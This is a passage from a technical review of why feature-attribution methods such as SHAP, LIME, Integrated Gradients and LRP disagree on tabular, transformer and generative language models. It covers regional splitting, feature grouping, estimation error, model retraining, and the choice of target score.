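*GRANITE* finds such regions with a decision tree. The procedure tries many splits on each feature, recomputes both attributions in the two resulting parts, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It repeats this within each part until the tree reaches a maximum depth or the parts become too small. Finally, it undoes splits that reduced disagreement too little to justify an extra region.

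The main test used a dataset of hourly bike rentals with ten features describing time and weather. The tree split the data by working day and hour, which makes sense, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The next table shows how much of the original disagreement remained on test data, as a range over boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest:

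| Effects compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and full (interactions) | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Marginal and conditional (correlations) | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |

These percentages measure differences between scores, not rankings. Laberge and colleagues explain that theoretical guarantees for rankings are very hard to obtain. Scores that nearly match usually give the same ranking, but features with close scores can still swap places.

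Splitting the data into regions also changes what the scores measure. Within the region where X₂ = 1, X₂ never varies and gets a score of zero, even though it decides whether X₁ raises or lowers the output. A reader who sees the regional scores without the region's definition would miss this. The approach works best when effects change abruptly, since smooth changes may need many regions. The experiments used only tabular data. Text could be split by a rule such as "contains the word *not*", but a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, and the effect of "not" depends on its position.

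### Grouping features that interact

Another option is to change the features without splitting the data. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) studied methods that score groups of features, such as patches of pixels. They proved that interactions between different groups cause the disagreements among the methods they cover, which include leave-one-out, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Without such interactions, a single attribution is optimal under all the faithfulness metrics they consider. The same interactions cause those metrics to disagree with one another.

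In the three-word examples, we can treat a and b as one feature that is either present or absent as a whole. In both examples, removing the pair lowers the target score by 1, and adding it raises the score by 1 whether or not c is already there. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value therefore both give (1, 0.3) in the first example and (1, 0.6) in the second, so the pair always ranks first. Interactions inside a group don't make the methods disagree, because the methods no longer have to divide them among its words.

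Laberge and Ahmad applied this idea by grouping features, which reduced disagreement on tables and images. Their result also gives another reason, besides the averaging of noise, why LIME and KernelSHAP agreed so well when Krishna and colleagues had them score whole image regions. However, grouping loses detail. If all features go into one group, every method that satisfies completeness gives it the same score, f(x) − f(x′), which is useless as an explanation. Even with smaller groups, a user may not know what the members do together, and Laberge and Ahmad leave open in their slides how to interpret a group's contribution.

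In text, the fragments of a word are an obvious group to start with, and "not bad" is another natural one. But self-attention lets any token interact with any other, so the groups that would make methods agree may not be phrases a reader would recognise.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Methods that agree can still be uninformative. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. A method is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem requires only a moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, and it applies to tasks such as describing how the model behaves near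 an input or finding features it should not rely on.

For a model with one feature, completeness forces the feature's score to equal f(x) − f(x′). Two such models can both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, even though one is rising at the input and the other is falling. Both get a score of 1, so a user cannot tell from the score whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. A method has more freedom in dividing the total among several features, but the theorem shows that the problem can still occur if the method is linear. It does not show that the problem occurs for every model.

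Later papers describe the theorem in ways that change its meaning:

- Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. They can, since Integrated Gradients has both.
- *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the result as showing that linear models cannot accurately capture complex ones. That is a statement about approximation, while the original is about what a user can infer from the scores.
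- Sarpong and Commey conclude from it that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. But two methods could give identical scores and both fail at the user's task.

The theorem therefore does not explain why leave-one-out and the Shapley value conflict. It does give a reason not to treat agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients as confirmation, because both are among the methods that can fail. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. For example, someone who wants to know whether a classifier would change its answer without a certain sentence can delete the sentence and rerun the classifier.

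### Estimation error

The scores in the three-word examples are exact, but on real models most methods only estimate theirs. In the second example, ab + 0.6c, the exact Shapley values rank c first. If software samples 10 random orders, its estimate for a is the share of those orders in which a comes after b, and its estimate for b is the remaining share. Word c then ranks first alone in only 25% of runs, ties for first in 41%, and ranks below a or b in 34%. With 100 orders, c ranks first in 94% of runs.

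Integrated Gradients has no random error with a fixed baseline, but using too few steps can also change the ranking. With four steps, each using the gradient at the end of its interval, a and b get 0.625 instead of 0.5 and overtake c. A user can detect this error by checking completeness, since the scores sum to 1.85 but the target score changed by only 1.6. The same check can't detect errors in the sampled Shapley values, which sum to the correct total even when the individual values are wrong. KernelSHAP also forces its scores to sum to the correct total, so a user has to rerun it with a new random seed to see the error.

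Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on a neural network trained on a table of breast cancer measurements with 30 columns, using different background samples each time. They called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. With 50 background rows per run, 11% of pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows, 4% were. When they trained 20 networks instead of rerunning KernelSHAP on one, 87% of pairs were unstable.

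### Disagreement between equally good models

The 87% figure reflects a different kind of disagreement, in which the method stayed the same and the model changed. Part of the instability may come from the data, because each training run also used its own split into training and test rows. For boosted trees on the same dataset, keeping the rows fixed lowered the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

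Correlated features make this kind of disagreement likely. If two columns carry nearly the same information, one network may rely on the first and another on the second with equal accuracy. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can then have all of these properties:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model in the class.
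- Complete: it decides every pair of features. This differs from the completeness of scores.

The proof starts with two models, one that scores feature j above feature k and one that does the opposite. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for the second model, which contradicts that model's scores. The main step to justify is the assumption that both models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they do whenever the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them.

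Correlation alone is not enough to make two features often swap places in importance rankings. In boosted-tree models of the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in 2%. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that swapped more than 10% of the time.

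The proposed remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more models and to accept ties between interchangeable features. This suits a scientist who wants to know which variables matter for a disease. It is less helpful for someone who has to explain a decision by one deployed model, since the average may describe what other models would have relied on. A faithful and complete ranking is still possible for that single model under the theorem, but the theorem does not explain why two methods disagree about the model.

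Caraker and colleagues also studied tokens, making 10 copies of DistilBERT with small random changes to the attention weights and scoring each token by the average attention it received. Of 59 pairs of adjacent tokens, 88% were unstable. "Extremely" and "poor" swapped places in half of the copies. But random changes may make a model worse. Fine-tuning the model on SST-2 with five different seeds is closer to what developers do. In that test, only 14.5% of pairs were unstable, and the full rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.96. The unstable pairs included "not" and "bad", which had a flip rate of 40%.

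Caraker and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because their theorem does not formally cover attention scores, which are not Shapley values. The sample is also only five models, so one model that orders a pair differently is enough to push that pair over the 10% threshold. Still, if 14.5% is roughly right, retraining changes attention rankings much less than switching attribution methods changed token rankings in Neely and colleagues' DistilBERT experiments, where the average tau was 0.11.

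A change in attributions after retraining can also mean several things. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separate how many equally accurate models exist, how often those models give different predictions, and how often they reach the same prediction from different features. Only the last is a disagreement between explanations, so they compared attributions only where two models predicted the same class. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying either the initial weights, the order of the training data or dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between the models' top features the most. On images, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effects. Larger sets of equally accurate networks did not necessarily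 agree less on attributions, so agreement has to be measured directly.

### Checking whether two methods conflict

For two attributions of one prediction by one model, the four checks of Sarpong and Commey sort out most of these causes. The examples above show how much each can matter:

| Check | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Do both methods explain the same target score for the same features? | One method ranks words and the other ranks fragments of words |
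| Do they treat absent features alike? | X₃ and X₄ swap places between the marginal and conditional versions |
| Do they use the same baseline? | Word c moves from last to first when a typical text replaces an empty one |
| Would more computation leave both results unchanged? | Ten random orders put c first in only 25% of runs |

The first check needs extra care with generated text, where there are many possible target scores. If a check fails, the user can often fix the mismatch and recompute the attributions, for example by adding up token attributions within each word or by giving both methods the same baseline. Some mismatches can't be fixed this way; the plain gradient, for example, has no baseline to match.

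Methods can pass all four checks and still disagree. Leave-one-out and the exact Shapley value pass them in both three-word examples but pick different top words, because they assign credit for interactions differently. More computation cannot resolve this disagreement. Sarpong and Commey argue that in such cases, asking which method is correct usually amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers.

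Someone deciding whether to delete one word from a text should use leave-one-out, since it measures exactly that change. Someone who wants to divide the whole target score among the words needs a complete method such as the Shapley value. When the two methods conflict, it also helps to remove words in pairs. In the first example, deleting a or b alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the target score from 1.3 to 0.3. This shows that a and b are redundant, which neither list of scores can show on its own.

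## Position, word type and embedding effects in transformers

Attribution methods treat a transformer's embeddings, position information and attention layers differently, which gives them further reasons to disagree.

### Classifiers with nothing to learn

Applying an attribution method to a model for which no token should matter can expose the method's own biases. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random sequences of about 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another used only full stops and commas, and the last contained shuffled punctuation marks that each occurred once.

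They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a larger encoder from 2024, ten times each with different random seeds. As intended, the models predicted the labels about as well as chance. They then applied the six attribution methods from the study of dynamic k. For each of 1,000 test sequences, they recorded the position and type of the highest-scored token. An unbiased method would give its highest score to every position and every type equally often.

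To compare two distributions P and Q of such picks, they used the Jensen-Shannon distance. With mᵢ as the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, it is

√( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Kamp and colleagues computed three measures from it:

- Seed variation: the average distance between two training runs of the same model, for one method.
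- Overall bias: the distance between a method's picks, pooled over the ten runs, and a uniform distribution.
- Divergence from other methods: the average distance between a method's pooled picks and those of each other method.

The table shows the overall bias, averaged over the three datasets:

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word type, BERT | Word type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
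| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients×Input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The position and word-type columns are on different scales. A method that always picked the first of 20 positions would score 0.92, but one that always picked full stops over commas would score only 0.56.

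The plain gradient has the largest average bias in every column. On ModernBERT, it strongly favoured the start of the sequences made up of full stops and commas. Integrated Gradients was more balanced across positions on the same data, but picked full stops more often than commas.

ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of the 18 combinations of method and dataset, but more word-type bias in 15. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off. They had speculated that ModernBERT's rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention layers by an angle that depends on position, might reduce both biases. But ModernBERT also differs from BERT in size and pretraining data, and two models are too few to show that reducing one bias increases the other.

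A non-uniform distribution doesn't prove that a method is wrong. A network trained on random labels still computes something, and its output might depend most on the first token. The variation between seeds suggests that the individual model matters. For positions, this variation averaged 0.26 on BERT and 0.21 on ModernBERT, while random picks would give about 0.08. Kamp and colleagues reply that if the model were the only source of bias, all the methods would show the same bias, and they do not. This is a good argument that the methods respond differently to the same model, but it doesn't show which response is correct.

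The method that diverged most from the others also had the largest overall position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the largest overall word-type bias in four of them. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that outlying explanations are more likely to be unreliable. However, part of the match is arithmetic, because if most methods pick positions almost evenly, a method that is far from even must also be far from them. Two common faithfulness tests, which delete the top token or keep only that token, gave scores near zero for every method and did not single out the plain gradient.

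### The test on causal sentences

Kamp and colleagues also tested the methods on a task that the models could learn: recognising statements of cause and effect in texts on topics such as climate change and traffic. Each input had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the data contained all six orderings of each triple, so every sentence appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end. If a method's scores depended only on content, its top-scoring token would fall in each of the three positions a third of the time.

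Both models were almost perfect at the task. On BERT, the top token was in the last sentence slightly too often, especially for non-causal inputs. ModernBERT was less biased overall, with bias scores of 0.01 to 0.03 on non-causal inputs. On causal inputs, its scores ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. A method would score 0.11 if it chose one place about 46% of the time and split the rest evenly.

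On causal inputs, the method furthest from the others was again the most biased. This was Integrated Gradients on BERT and Partition SHAP on ModernBERT, not the plain gradient, so dropping the method that did worst on random data would not have removed the most biased method on causal inputs.

The three causal sentences are also redundant, since any one of them might be enough for the prediction. Methods divide credit among redundant features differently, as with "superb" and "excellent" in the three-word example, so some of the differences between methods may be due to redundancy rather than position.

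### Different tokens in the same phrase

Two methods may select different tokens from the same part of a sentence. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens looked for this in a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the top four tokens from each of the same six methods.

About 10% of the top tokens were punctuation for Gradient×Input and both versions of Integrated Gradients, but not for the other methods. Nearly every input consists of two sentences that end in full stops, so a full stop can hardly help the model choose a label. One suggested explanation is that these methods find roughly the right place in the sentence but not the right token.

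The clearest example comes from two-word noun phrases such as "the ships". In 1,963 of these phrases, the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, LIME and Partition SHAP each selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them. In 899 of those, Gradient×Input selected the determiner, usually without the noun. A token-level comparison counts each such case as a disagreement, although both methods selected the same phrase.

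They then used a parser to divide the texts into phrases, about 15 for every 24 tokens. With dynamic k, average agreement between two methods was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases, on the scale where 0.5 means no overlap. Random selections would score 0.54 and 0.57, so agreement appears to exceed chance by more on phrases (0.12) than on tokens (0.07).

However, these chance levels assume four selected tokens, and dynamic k selected more than four on average. The paper also has a fairer baseline, which shuffles each method's own scores and so keeps the number of selected tokens about the same. Averaged over the six methods, this baseline is 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The improvement over it is only about 0.03 at both levels. Some pairs of methods pick different words from the same phrase, but the evidence that phrases reduce disagreement in general is weak.

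Comparing methods by phrase can also hide a disagreement that matters. If one method selects "not" and another selects "bad" in the same phrase, they appear to agree, but a user who wants to know whether the negation affected the model's output needs the token scores.

Methods that use a model's internal activations can also rank function words highest. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) compares three such methods on BERT, using a review that praises a film's "charm". One ranks "to" highest, another highlights only "enough" and "memorable", and the paper's own method ranks "enough" and "charm" highest. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the advantages of that method.

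### The path between embeddings

Integrated Gradients uses gradients at points between the baseline and the input. For a photograph with a black baseline, the halfway point is a darker photograph. For text, the point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token usually doesn't correspond to any word. The model did not learn to process such vectors, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles real text.

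In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) proposed a path that stays closer to real words. Starting from the input word, their method picks a suitable neighbour in the vocabulary and adjusts its embedding so that every dimension moves towards the baseline. It then repeats this step from that neighbour until it reaches the baseline. On film review sentences with DistilBERT, the method cut the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.34 to 0.23.

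Two paths with the same endpoints can rank features differently. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) for any path, but the path determines how that total is divided among the features. For the function ab, with both features moving from 0 to 1, the straight line gives each a score of 0.5. If a moves first and b second, a gets 0 and b gets 1.

Sanyal and Ren tested their method by masking the 20% of words with the highest scores and measuring the change in the log-probability of the predicted class. It beat Integrated Gradients in most combinations of three models and three sentiment datasets. However, Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, found that this advantage depends on the baseline. The table gives results on SST-2, where more negative values are better:

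| Baseline | Method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Integrated Gradients | −0.95 | −0.73 | −0.66 |
| Padding | Discretized | −1.22 | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Padding | Sequential | −1.99 | −1.35 | −1.30 |
| Padding | Gradient×Input | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.45 |
| Mask | Integrated Gradients | −1.96 | −1.44 | −0.98 |
| Mask | Discretized | −1.69 | −0.82 | −0.78 |
| Mask | Sequential | −2.02 | −1.62 | −1.19 |
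| Mask | Gradient×Input | −0.41 | −0.20 | −0.26 |

The discretized path performed better than the straight path in eight of nine settings across the three datasets when padding was the baseline. The straight path performed better in all nine when the baseline was the mask token, which represents a missing word in these models' training. The padding and mask results may not be directly comparable, because Gradient×Input's results also changed on RoBERTa and BERT even though it has no baseline. The test itself probably changed, perhaps in the token that replaced the masked words.

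Enguehard's own method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. For each word, the scores of the embedding dimensions add up to

f(x) − f(x with word i masked)

This is the leave-one-out score with a mask token as the baseline. The sequential method must therefore rank tokens exactly as leave-one-out does, apart from numerical error. It also needs much more computation. At 50 steps per word, a 25-word sentence takes 1,250 gradient computations, compared with 26 forward passes for leave-one-out. Its strong results are less surprising because the test also masks words. Its disagreement with ordinary Integrated Gradients is partly the familiar disagreement about how to divide interactions.

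Integrated Gradients and the sequential method can disagree within a word. For "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest", both highlight "junk", but Integrated Gradients also highlights the fragment "gr" of "greasiest", while the sequential method highlights "ea".

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), another variant, places evenly spaced points on the straight line and replaces them with nearby words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* considers eight versions of ordinary Integrated Gradients, which differ in the baseline, the number of steps and whether the target score is a logit or a probability. For images, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) proves that certain theoretically optimal paths reduce to straight lines, which leaves only the baseline to improve. The proof does not cover text, but Enguehard's results also suggest that the baseline deserves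 at least as much attention as the path.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) objects that Integrated Gradients gives only zeros when the whole path from the baseline to the input lies in a flat region of the model. But in that case the target score is the same at both ends, so there is no difference to explain. The example is better seen as another reason to choose the baseline carefully.

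### Integrated Gradients on decoders

Most decoders have no trained mask token to use as a baseline, and they were never trained to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined gradients along the Integrated Gradients path in LLaMA-3.2, using a zero baseline. Near the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, because the model tends to direct attention there. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. In one example, where the model predicted that a person was "liberal", the plain gradient pointed to "Columbia", while Integrated Gradients gave disproportionately high scores to early tokens.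 Liu and colleagues used the length of each token's score vector, which discards signs, so positive and negative contributions could not cancel as they do in the usual sum.

They conclude that Integrated Gradients performs poorly on large language models, but their own measurements are more mixed. They replaced the highest-scored tokens with padding and measured the effect on the prediction. The table shows their results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where more negative values are again better:

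| Model | Integrated Gradients | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Integrated Gradients is clearly worse on the LLaMA models, but the two methods perform equally well on Qwen and Gemma. Methods with equal results can still rank features differently, but a poor integration path evidently does not seriously harm results on some decoders.

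### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) needs neither a path nor a baseline. It starts with the logit and passes it backward as "relevance", keeping the total constant from layer to layer apart from what bias terms absorb. If neuron i has activation zᵢ and feeds neuron j through the weight wᵢⱼ, it receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

so each input gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed. Attention layers need an extra rule because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the text: the attention weight and the value vector, which carries the content that the model copies from a token. Three methods handle this differently:

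- LRP treats the attention weight as a constant, so all the relevance goes to the value vector.
- AttnLRP gives half to each, and passes the attention weight's half back to the vectors that determined where the model attended.
- ALTI-Logit also treats attention weights as constants. It traces the contributions of attention layers back to the tokens, but not those of the small networks between them, so part of the logit reaches no token.

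Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product has a relevance of 2. LRP assigns all of that relevance to the value, while AttnLRP assigns 1 to the value and 1 to the weight. A word that mainly directs attention to another word can therefore receive a high relevance score with AttnLRP and a low one with LRP.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that LRP and AttnLRP are modified forms of Gradient×Input. In a linear layer, the LRP rule and Gradient×Input give the same result, so the methods differ only in how they treat the non-linear parts, such as attention and normalisation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a similar method, RelP, which also changes the backward pass and then applies Gradient×Input.

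Some transformers add a position vector to each token's embedding, and LRP can split the relevance between the two. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions ignored the position's share, so total relevance did not stay constant. They add that share to the token's score, and have a corresponding rule for rotary encodings. This can change the ranking, because a token may now score highly partly because of its position. Their version outperformed AttnLRP in their tests, but a user who only wants to know which words mattered may prefer to keep the two shares separate.

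### Finding the subject of a verb

The papers that introduced AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit and LRP for transformers each reported that their own method did best. Arras and colleagues compared these three methods with two gradient methods on about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Every sentence had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The target score was the logit of the predicted form minus that of the other form, and the subject counted as the correct attribution.

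The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 87 | 89 | 69 | 61 |
| LRP | 69 | 56 | 74 | 82 | 69 | 75 |
| AttnLRP | 78 | 64 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 89 |
| Gradient | 78 | 56 | 59 | 58 | 28 | 28 |
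| Gradient×Input | 29 | 21 | 26 | 32 | 37 | 38 |
| Random scores | 8 | 8 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 24 |

AttnLRP was best on LLaMA, ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2, and the plain gradient matched AttnLRP on BERT base. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families. On LLaMA, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the beginning-of-text token, which may have pushed the subject out of the top two in some sentences.

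On LLaMA-3.2 3B, AttnLRP found the subject in 89% of sentences and the plain gradient in 28%, so the two methods selected different top tokens in at least 61% of sentences. The plain gradient was barely better than random scores on LLaMA, though it tied for first on BERT base. A method's success on one transformer is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

The subject is a reasonable but imperfect standard. A model could also use determiners such as "these" and "a", which reveal whether a noun is singular or plural. The reference answer was a single token in 85% to 97% of the inputs, usually just the noun, so a method that correctly identified the determiner as the model's cue would often be marked wrong. Errors in the reference answers can matter even more. An earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit used the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to another verb. In that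 evaluation, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the best-placed correct token) on GPT-2 small was about 0.60. Arras and colleagues found 0.81 with the corrected subjects.

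## Attribution when the model generates text

A decoder computes a new set of probabilities for every token of its answer, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these predictions. For a prompt x and an answer of m tokens,

p(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Every answer token except the last is first an output and then an input to later predictions. Attribution therefore has no single target score comparable to a classifier's logit, and no obvious list of features.

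The number of scores grows quickly. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has 8 tokens. A 6-token answer gives 8 × 6 = 48 scores, one for each pair of question token and answer token. If earlier answer tokens can receive scores too, there are another 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15.

One way to get a single list is to explain the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values, the attribution of a sum is the sum of the attributions, so software can explain each answer token separately and add the results. Adding doesn't work for the length of the gradient vector, or for LIME with a cap on the number of words. The sum also weights every answer token equally, so for the answer "The capital of France is Paris",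 the ranking partly reflects why the answer begins with "The".

### What the user has to choose

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores on a generative model have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things: the target score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates it, and the features that can receive credit. For decoders, this gives three common settings:

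| Setting | Target score | What stays fixed | Features that can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log-probability of one token | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned | log-probability of one token | generated prefix | prompt |
| Span-level | log-probability of a whole passage | the generated passage | prompt |

Attributions in the local and prompt-conditioned settings can differ and both be correct. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". In the local setting, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely, while in the prompt-conditioned setting most of it goes to "black".

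Keeping the prefix fixed means that it stays in the input at its real value while the method varies everything else. This can rank tokens differently than computing all the scores and deleting those of the prefix. In the earlier formula ab + 0.6c, let a be a generated token and b and c prompt tokens. If all three can receive credit, Integrated Gradients gives b a score of 0.5 and c a score of 0.6, so c ranks first. If a stays fixed at 1, the formula becomes b + 0.6c and b ranks first, because b now receives all the credit for its interaction with a.

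Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of confusing the first two settings. For example, a developer finds an invented fact in a summary and runs an attribution method on that token. Most of the credit goes to earlier words in the summary, so the developer concludes that the source document was not responsible. But the method only measured which tokens helped predict that one. To find out what in the document contributed, the developer should hold the summary's earlier words fixed and assign credit only to the document's tokens.

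The prompt-conditioned setting can also be misleading. If the summary has already named "Mr Smith", a later "Smith" may depend very little on the document when the earlier mention is held fixed, even though the name originally came from the document.

Software leaves most of these decisions to the user. The *Attribution Methods* page in the documentation for Inseq, a library for explaining text generators, lists separate settings for the target score, the start and end of the passage to explain, and the treatment of already generated text.

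### One method, several rankings

To measure how much these choices matter, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a decoder that answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The answers had at most 16 tokens, the target score was the logit of each generated token, and the baseline was a zero embedding. In the local setting, the absolute scores were distributed as follows:

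| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat template, including the beginning-of-text token | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The model's own earlier tokens received slightly more attribution than the question did. Formatting tokens received the largest share, much of which went to the beginning-of-text token, which tends to attract attention even though it carries no content. Liu and colleagues also found raised scores for early tokens in one of their LLaMA-3.2 examples, and they explain them by the same tendency.

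Nguyen then kept the prefix fixed and compared the two rankings of the prompt tokens. In a further experiment, Nguyen changed only the target score, from the logit to the token's probability or log-probability.

| Change | Spearman's ρ | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix eligible or fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

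The last row may seem odd, since a token's probability rises whenever its log-probability does. The derivatives explain it. Let z be the logit of the generated token, and let zᵥ and pᵥ be the logit and probability of each token v in the vocabulary. Then

∂(log p)/∂xᵢ = ∂z/∂xᵢ − Σ pᵥ · ∂zᵥ/∂xᵢ

∂p/∂xᵢ = p · ∂(log p)/∂xᵢ

The first formula implies that a prompt token that raises every logit equally gets credit for the logit but none for the log-probability. The second implies that the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by p. At the input, p is a single number, so the plain gradient ranks the tokens identically for the probability and the log-probability. But Integrated Gradients multiplies by a different p at every point on the path, so its scores for the probability mostly reflect the part of the path where the answer is already fairly likely.

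Leave-one-out would also give the same order for probability and log-probability, because the removal that lowers one most also lowers the other most. The 0.47 result for Integrated Gradients therefore does not generalise to every method.

Still, Spearman correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 are low for a single method. Different methods had similar correlations, 0.42 to 0.80, on sparse autoencoder features, though those come from another model and another kind of feature. The average pair of methods on DistilBERT disagreed more, with a tau of 0.11, compared with roughly 0.32 to 0.45 here if the scores are normally distributed. So changing one setting can reorder the tokens about as much as switching between some pairs of methods. If one team explains the logit with Integrated Gradients and another explains the log-probability with LIME, their rankings may differ mainly because they explained different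 quantities.

The study used only one attribution method, and all four comparisons come from one model and 120 short answers. In an answer of 16 tokens, the prefix never has more than 15, so its share could be much larger in a long answer. Some of the reordering may also be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients was inaccurate on this model.

### Expert routing and completeness

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves the embeddings from the baseline to the input, the router can switch to different experts, which makes the target score jump.

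Gradients do not capture jumps. For example, a function that is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it has a gradient of 0 everywhere except at the jump. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the feature a score of 0 even though the function rises by 1, and using more steps does not help.

Nguyen measured the error as the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the target score, divided by that change. When the router could switch experts along the path, the median error over 60 questions was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 steps and 47% at 200 steps. Nguyen then fixed the experts along the whole path to those the router selected for the real input. The median error fell to 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200 steps, and at 200 steps the error was lower on 57 of the 60 questions. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, showed a similar pattern, although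 the error did not reach zero there either.

When the router is frozen, the scores describe a model that cannot switch experts. They leave out a word's effect on which experts process other tokens, even if that effect is the main reason the word matters.

For comparison, Nguyen tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens in an order set during generation. Replaying that order keeps the discrete choices off the path. The base model's error fell from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256, and the instruction-tuned version's was 13% at 2,048. The two kinds of model differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the frozen-router experiment.

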